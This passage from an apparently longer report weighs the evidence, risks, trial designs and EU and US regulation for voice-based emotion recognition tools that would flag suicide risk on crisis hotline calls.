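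If asking the question really takes so little effort, though, a counsellor could ask every caller. In the 2% example, using the tool instead of responding to nobody helps 152 callers at risk and leads to 2,548 unnecessary responses, about 17 for each caller helped. Responding to everybody instead of using the tool helps another 48 and adds 7,252 unnecessary responses, about 151 for each additional caller helped. The tool is therefore the best choice only if helping one caller at risk justifies more than 17 unnecessary responses but fewer than 151. A single question is probably a small enough burden to justify more than 151, which makes asking everyone better. Sending an ambulance is a far greater burden, so fewer unnecessary responses would be justified.

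Some responses to an alert do little harm but are in short supply, such as a follow-up call the next day. Suppose a hotline can make 500 follow-up calls for every 10,000 callers, of whom 340 are at high risk. Choosing callers at random would reach about 17 of them. If the tool's scores follow bell curves, choosing the 500 highest scores would reach about 117. Allocating scarce, low-harm responses is the strongest case for using a tool with a low positive predictive value (PPV), but it depends on the tool finding callers whom the counsellor has not already identified, and agreement with raters can't show that.

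### Emergency dispatch

Under the 988 Lifeline's policy, emergency dispatch is a last resort, and counsellors sent emergency services on about 2% of calls in the largest dataset. If every alert from the voice tool led to a dispatch, that share would rise to 28%.

Nobody proposes this, but alerts could do harm even if they only occasionally changed a counsellor's decision. Among those calls to the 988 line, there were about 83 involuntary dispatches per 10,000. If one false alarm in 20 persuaded a counsellor to send help against the caller's wishes, there would be about 126 more per 10,000 calls, more than doubling the total.

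Callers have reason to fear emergency visits. Police often respond to mental health crisis calls to 911, the general US emergency number, and *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* cites research linking their involvement to arrests, injuries and shootings. In a 2023 poll cited by Drapeau, 41% of US adults worried that using 988 would bring the police, and 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital. If false alarms led to more visits, some people in danger might stop calling. Iyer and colleagues add that an unnecessary dispatch can take an ambulance away from another emergency.

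With the same bell curves, raising the cut-off to reach 99% specificity would still leave almost two thirds of alerts wrong, and the tool would miss about 84% of the callers at high risk. Even a correct alert doesn't always mean that emergency services should be sent. Gould and colleagues studied 491 imminent-risk calls to US crisis centres in 2012, and in 192 of them counsellors judged that the risk had fallen enough to make an emergency response unnecessary.

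Failing to send help can be just as serious. Mishara and colleagues monitored calls to US crisis centres in 2003 and 2004 and heard 33 in which a suicide attempt was under way. Emergency services went out in only six, and in ten the counsellor did not start any rescue. These findings led to the network's guidelines on imminent risk. The counsellors already knew about the danger in those calls, so an alert about the caller's voice would not have changed much.

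### False reassurance

At a prevalence of 3.4%, about 98.9% of the callers whom the voice tool does not flag are not at high risk, compared with 96.6% of all callers. The tool would miss 82 of the 340 callers at high risk, and a counsellor who took the lack of an alert as a sign of safety might ask them fewer questions.

An invented example shows how relying on the tool when it gives no alert could cancel out the benefit of its alerts. Of 100 high-risk callers, a counsellor working alone recognises 90 and the tool flags 76. Their errors are unrelated. The tool flags about eight of the ten callers she would miss, and she acts on half of those alerts, so she helps about four more people. But the tool also misses 24 callers, about 22 of whom she would have recognised alone. If the lack of an alert leads her to overlook one in five of those 22, she misses about four people she would otherwise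 have helped. If the tool and the counsellor both tend to miss callers who sound calm, the gain from the alerts is smaller.

Counsellors may take the absence of an alert to mean that a caller is at low risk. A hotline can reduce this danger by never displaying a "low risk" result and by requiring counsellors to ask the same questions whether or not an alert appears. Only a trial in a live service can show whether counsellors are still reassured when no alert appears.

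## Trying the tool in a live service, and the rules that apply

A hotline should try the tool on live calls in stages, so that a tool that fails early never affects a caller.

Before that, the developers should report their model according to TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024 for studies that develop or test prediction models. The hotline can then use PROBAST+AI (2025) to judge whether the choice of participants, predictors, outcome or analysis could have biased the results. PROBAST+AI suits this field better than QUADAS-2, which Jordan and colleagues used. For example, the hotline would mark down Iyer and colleagues' study under participants for leaving out the 236 moderate-risk calls, and under analysis for selecting voice measures using all the calls.

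### A silent run

In a silent run, the tool scores live calls but nobody at the service sees the output. Su and colleagues and the Australian team both studied calls chosen after the event. A silent run includes every call, even those with a bad line, a television in the background or a caller who hangs up after a minute. The researchers fix the model, the cut-off and the alert rule before it starts.

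A live test should measure how many calls the tool can score at all, how long an alert takes to appear and what share of calls it flags. It should also measure sensitivity and positive predictive value for whole calls, overall and by subgroup, against the judgments of raters who have not seen the tool's output. If 3.4% of calls are high-risk, the test needs about 2,900 calls to include 100 high-risk ones, which is enough to estimate sensitivity to within about eight percentage points. If the tool is meant to predict behaviour over 12 months, the test also needs a year of follow-up.

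Before the run begins, the hotline should write down its reasons for stopping. Reasonable ones are that the tool leaves one call in ten unscored, raises more alerts than staff could answer, or misses far more high-risk callers in one group than in others.

An ethical objection to silent runs is that the tool may correctly flag someone in danger while nobody acts. The usual reply is that callers still get normal care, and that an untested alert doesn't establish that a caller is in danger. That reply weakens as evidence for the tool builds up, so the run needs an end date and an independent monitor who can see the results.

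### A supervised pilot

In a pilot, a few trained counsellors see the tool's output on real calls while a supervisor listens and can overrule the tool. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting early live use of AI decision support, covers this stage. Under this guideline, researchers should describe the users and their training, how often users followed or rejected the advice, what errors and harms occurred, and whether use changed with experience.

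Hotlines should also record call length, hang-ups, emergency dispatches and how often counsellors ask about suicide when no alert appears. If counsellors ask less often in these calls during the pilot than they did in the silent run, they are probably taking the lack of an alert as reassurance.

Some harms are frequent enough for a numerical stopping rule. The 988 Lifeline has about 83 involuntary dispatches per 10,000 calls, so we would expect about eight in a pilot of 1,000 calls. If the hotline stopped the pilot at 15 or more, a tool that left that rate unchanged would trigger the rule about 2% of the time, while one that raised it to 209 per 10,000, as in the earlier example of counsellors acting on one false alarm in 20, would trigger it about 93% of the time.

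UMass Chan Medical School's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention and Mental Health Support* (2026), a tip sheet for researchers, recommends including people with experience of suicidal despair in the design of such tools. They could help decide what a counsellor should say after an alert, since a caller may realise from a sudden change of subject that they have been flagged.

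### A controlled trial

A trial compares callers whose counsellors have the tool with callers whose counsellors don't. Randomising individual calls is simplest, but a counsellor who sees alerts on half her calls may start to listen differently on the other half. Randomising counsellors or whole centres avoids most of this problem. CONSORT-AI, an extension of the standard reporting rules for randomised trials, sets out what the trial's report should include.

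A trial of the tool should measure outcomes that matter to callers, not just agreement with a risk rating or how well calls are sorted. *When AI Listens First*, which mathematically models helplines where callers first talk to an AI system, found that better triage doesn't necessarily lead to better outcomes, partly because waiting and abandoned calls also matter.

Callers can report whether the call helped. Psychiatric News (2025) describes interviews with 437 adults, all rated suicidal by their counsellors, about two weeks after they called the US Lifeline. According to Gould (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*, nearly 98% thought the call had helped and 88.1% thought it had stopped them from killing themselves. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because they exclude people who had died or refused an interview.

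Callers' ratings also leave little room for improvement. Showing a rise from 88.1% to 92% would take about 920 interviewed callers per group. Callers who speak to the same counsellor tend to have similar experiences, so if each counsellor contributed 20 callers and the correlation among their ratings was 0.05, the requirement would nearly double to about 1,800 per group. The ratings may be more useful for detecting harm. They were strongly associated with how well the counsellor connected with the caller, so a tool that distracts counsellors could lower them noticeably.

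Later suicidal behaviour is the most important outcome, and it needs the largest trial. Suppose a tool directs follow-up calls to people whom counsellors rated low or moderate risk, about 4% of whom engage in a suicidal act within a year. A trial would need about 5,300 callers per group, with complete follow-up, to show a reduction to 3%.

A trial of that size is difficult but conceivable. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Decreasing abandonment of calls to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* describes a cluster randomised trial of a new recorded message and hold music on the live US line.

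A trial could also compare the voice tool with extra staff, which would help a service decide how to spend its money. In *Enhancing suicidal risk detection in 911 calls*, mental health counsellors placed in an emergency call centre identified more than fourteen times as many suicide threats as the ordinary call-takers did. The counsellors had more time and clinical training.

### What services have tried

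No hotline or clinic appears to have published a trial of speech emotion recognition, or any other voice-based suicide risk tool, on live calls. The published work consists of prototypes, small pilots and related software.

The closest prototype is for addiction helplines. *AI-Enabled Real-Time Emotion Recognition in Addiction Helplines Using SenseVoice-S* (Gökkaya, Mioch and Todorova, 2026) describes a real-time system meant to help operators who take calls from relatives of people with substance use disorders. The researchers tested it on CREMA-D, an acted English dataset, and in a small user study, and report moderate accuracy. The tests show that the software can keep up with a conversation, but they give little evidence about real callers.

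Asia Business Daily's *HelpTeacher Launches Pilot Operation of "AI Unmanned Counseling Room"* describes a South Korean company's 2025 pilot of a system that analyses a user's voice, face and text while a chatbot talks to them. In a crisis, the system texts an alert to connect the user to a counsellor. The announcement doesn't say how many alerts were correct.

*A Feasibility Study Using a Machine Learning Suicide Risk Prediction Model* reports on recordings made in real therapy sessions. Ten therapists used a phone app to record 267 interviews with 60 students in eight schools, and models trained on two earlier studies estimated suicide risk from the students' words. The best AUC was 0.78, with a published interval of 0.72 to 0.84. If each of the 60 students counted once, the interval would be about 0.66 to 0.90. The study shows that therapists can fit recording into their work, but it did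 not examine vocal emotion.

The most advanced trial is connected to the 988 Lifeline, though it evaluates counsellors. Lyssn's *The Use of Voice-Based AI in 988 Crisis Counseling* registers a study of 50 call-takers at Protocall, a US crisis call company. For four weeks the software runs in the background without giving feedback. The researchers then randomly assign call-takers either to receive feedback on how they assess suicide risk or to continue as usual for 12 weeks before receiving it too. According to Protocall's *A 988 operator, faced with a flood of calls, turns to AI*, the companies planned to begin the trial only if a review showed that the AI performed well.

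This report recommends that order, with a silent period and a condition for going ahead. But the trial is small, with 25 call-takers per group. It can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.8 standard deviations, or somewhat smaller ones if the baseline weeks help to predict later performance. PlainTrial, a website that lists clinical trials, gives a start date of April 2024 and an estimated completion date of August 2026. No results seem to have appeared yet.

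Seattle's fire department skipped the public steps when it began using AI on live medical 911 calls in 2023. According to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), it also did not address a 2019 memo that warned of bias related to accents, disabilities and race. Experts have called for the department to suspend the software until a public evaluation is complete. A voice tool for suicide risk would raise the same concerns about accent and disability, and a silent run with results by subgroup is the easiest way to check them.

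### The counsellor dashboard and reliance on alerts

The best-known proposal for live use is a real-time dashboard to help operators choose how to respond to a caller. New Atlas reports that Alaa Nfissi, who developed the Concordia University model described earlier, hopes the model will lead to one. Nobody has published a test of such a dashboard with counsellors.

Unlike an alert, a dashboard shows labels continuously, including wrong ones. If it updated every seven seconds with the 77% accuracy of the best two-way model on the Beijing data, it would show about two wrong labels a minute. The counsellor would have to notice each one while listening to someone in distress, and if she could do that, she probably wouldn't need the display.

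Most evidence on how staff respond to automated advice comes from other parts of medicine. The most relevant trial, in Copenhagen, tested software that analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Blomberg and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, randomised 5,242 calls that the software had flagged as possible arrests, and showed dispatchers the alert on about half of them. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the confirmed arrests with alerts and 90.5% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the software alone had a higher sensitivity than dispatchers working without it. A tool can therefore detect more cases than staff on the same calls and still not improve their performance much.

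In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. This was often sensible because many of the alerts were unimportant, but the habit can extend to important ones.

At other times people follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately incorrect. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Reading a mammogram differs from talking to a caller, but the finding that the least experienced readers were the most easily misled may also apply to hotlines, many of which rely on volunteers.

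A hotline can run a similar experiment before its pilot. Counsellors would listen to recorded calls with correct alerts, wrong alerts or none, and rate the risk each time. The difference between their ratings with wrong alerts and with no alerts estimates the harm from over-reliance, without putting a caller in danger.

### Performance after launch

A tool that passes a trial can get worse later. The hotline may change its phone system, a news story may bring in different callers, or the developer may update the model. The simplest warning sign is a change in the share of calls flagged. If nothing has changed, a hotline with 2,000 calls a month and the 27.7% alert rate worked out earlier should see between about 25% and 31% of calls flagged in almost every month. A month outside that range is a reason to investigate.

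The alert rate can stay steady even if the alerts become less accurate, and sensitivity takes longer to check. A month of 2,000 calls includes about 68 at high risk, so a true sensitivity of 76% could be measured as anything from 65% to 85%. It would take about a year of data to detect a fall to 70%.

The tool's alerts also affect the ratings used to check it. A counsellor who sees an alert may ask more questions and rate the caller higher, which makes the tool look accurate. Hiding the alerts on a small random sample of calls keeps some ratings independent of the tool. This is easier to justify while the benefit of the alerts is uncertain. The hotline should repeat the silent run whenever the developer changes the model.

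### Consent on an anonymous line

Hotlines usually play a message about recording before the call connects. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report that the Beijing hotline's message covers both recording and anonymous use in research, and that they deleted personal details before their analysis. Staying on the line after such a message is a weak form of consent, because the alternative is to go without help. A hotline testing a voice tool should let callers refuse the analysis, by pressing a key or telling the counsellor, and still get the same service.

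Longer messages may drive callers away. The new 988 message in the trial described above was meant to reduce hang-ups and was about ten seconds shorter than the old one. A notice about AI would make the message longer. A service could randomise calls to hear or not hear a proposed notice while the tool is switched off, and count how many people hang up. Detecting a rise in hang-ups from 10% to 11% would take nearly 15,000 calls per group. A national line could do that within days or weeks, but a small one could not.

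Little is known about how callers react to having their voices analyzed. An article published by the Social Science Research Council cites an Australian survey in which the public and users of Lifeline, a crisis service, overwhelmingly preferred a real person to an automated system. A tool that analyzes calls answered by a person is different, but many US adults already worry that calling 988 will bring the police, and software that rates their risk from their voice may add to that worry. The trial's data would not include callers deterred by the tool, so researchers should also track the number of calls to the line and preferably compare it with the number at similar lines without the tool.

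Not telling callers about an AI tool is reasonable when the tool gives feedback on counsellors' skills. In WKBW's *A multi-year project looks at how AI can help*, an official at the US National Institute of Mental Health explained that callers would not know about the Lyssn software because it reviews recordings afterwards and does not affect the conversation. That argument doesn't extend to a tool that judges callers' emotions and may change what happens to them. Not telling callers also carries a risk if the practice comes out later, as in Seattle, where AI had analysed medical calls for more than two years without public disclosure, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).

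US rules allow an ethics board to waive consent if a study poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead without the waiver and does not harm participants' rights or welfare. A silent run might qualify, but a trial in which alerts can lead to an ambulance being sent probably would not.

The separate exception for emergency research covers life-threatening conditions in which people can't consent in time, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and participants could benefit directly. Researchers must also consult the community and publicise the study beforehand. Most callers can answer a question, so a study of a voice tool would rarely qualify. In the EU, data protection law lets a service process health data to protect someone's vital interests, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting.

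A recording made to help someone can later be used to train commercial software. In 2025 Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, reported that South Carolina's policy for its 988 service allowed it to share the content of conversations with partners, researchers or third parties. The federal agency responsible for 988 and the line's administrator replied that they carefully restrict access to identifying information, but did not answer the website's questions about sharing or selling recordings. In 2022 Crisis Text Line, a US charity, stopped sharing anonymised conversations with Loris, a company it had founded to sell customer-service software, after press coverage led to criticism.

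Removing names protects privacy less in audio than in text, because people can recognise a voice. One solution is to run the software where the recordings are kept. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* ran speech recognition and de-identification inside the helpline, so the recordings never left it. Emotion software could run the same way, although an outside validator would then need on-site access.

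### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes the voice. Software that works only from a transcript falls outside the definition. The Act affects a hotline through several rules with different dates:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and education | 2 February 2025 |
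| Duty to tell people that emotion recognition is analysing them | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for emotion recognition and for software that sorts or prioritises emergency calls | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

The two later dates come from the "digital omnibus", a set of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on the fixed dates. A service should check the consolidated text of the Act before relying on these dates.

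The ban generally doesn't cover callers to a public hotline, because they aren't at work or in education. Similarly, under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban doesn't stop a call centre from tracking its customers' emotions. A counselling line that a university runs for its students, or an employer for its staff, would probably need the exception for systems intended for medical or safety reasons. The guidelines interpret that exception narrowly and, for medical uses, point to approved medical devices.

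The ban does protect counsellors, because they are at work. Under the same guidelines, a call centre may not track its employees' emotions through their voices, except for some training uses that don't affect the person's job. A hotline tool that analyses the whole call would infer the counsellor's emotions along with the caller's, even if nobody intended it. Fines for prohibited uses can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

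The safest solution is for a live tool to discard the counsellor's audio channel before any analysis. Su and colleagues kept only the caller's channel. If the phone system mixes both voices into one channel, the software has to separate them first, and separation errors would send some of the counsellor's speech to the emotion classifier. A developer should measure how often that happens. A tool that scores counsellors' empathy would also require legal advice in the EU if it used the sound of their voices and not just their words.

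Under the duty to inform, a hotline in the EU has to tell callers if its tool recognises emotions, which did not happen in the US example. Once the high-risk rules apply, developers will also have to document their data, manage risks, keep logs and design the system so that a person can oversee it.

### Medical device rules

In both the EU and the US, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on the developer's stated purpose. A tool described as helping supervisors review call quality probably isn't a medical device, but one described as identifying callers at high risk of suicide may well be, even though suicide risk is not itself a disease.

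The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software intended to diagnose, predict or monitor disease, among other purposes. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so an outside body must assess it. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health, and class III if a wrong decision could cause death. A tool whose error could leave a suicidal caller without help might therefore belong in class III, the strictest class.

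US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation, but a voice tool is unlikely to qualify. The exemption excludes software that analyses a signal from a signal-acquisition system, which arguably includes a voice recording. The software must also support a health care professional, who must be able to independently review the basis for its recommendation. Many crisis counsellors are trained volunteers, and nobody can easily review the basis of a score computed from wav2vec 2.0 features. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets developers get a defined set of model updates approved in advance, which would suit a tool that each hotline has to adapt to its own callers.

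State laws can add further limits. A 2025 Illinois law on AI in therapy forbids licensed professionals from letting AI detect clients' emotions or mental states. Whether the law covers a crisis line depends on whether its counsellors are licensed and whether the call counts as therapy.

### The International Association for Suicide Prevention

The International Association for Suicide Prevention has no formal position on speech emotion recognition. In May 2026, its *Policy Positions* listed statements on subjects such as decriminalisation, funding and assisted suicide, but none on AI.

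IASP's *Online Safety, AI and Suicide Prevention at WHA79* (2026) reports on an event IASP coordinated at the World Health Assembly in Geneva. It warns that countries are adopting AI in detection and care before the evidence and safeguards are ready, and that human connection saves lives. The priorities it draws from the discussions include a properly funded handover to a trained person and more investment in human services. The panels mostly discussed social media and chatbots, but speakers also wanted policy to distinguish validated clinical tools from general-purpose chatbots. Calling a voice tool validated would be hard to justify without a live trial.

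The association is working on more specific guidance. IASP's *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention* describes a taskforce that plans to produce policy briefs, position statements and guidance for governments, practitioners and technology companies. Robinson (2026), in *President's Message*, reports on a webinar about AI in helplines.
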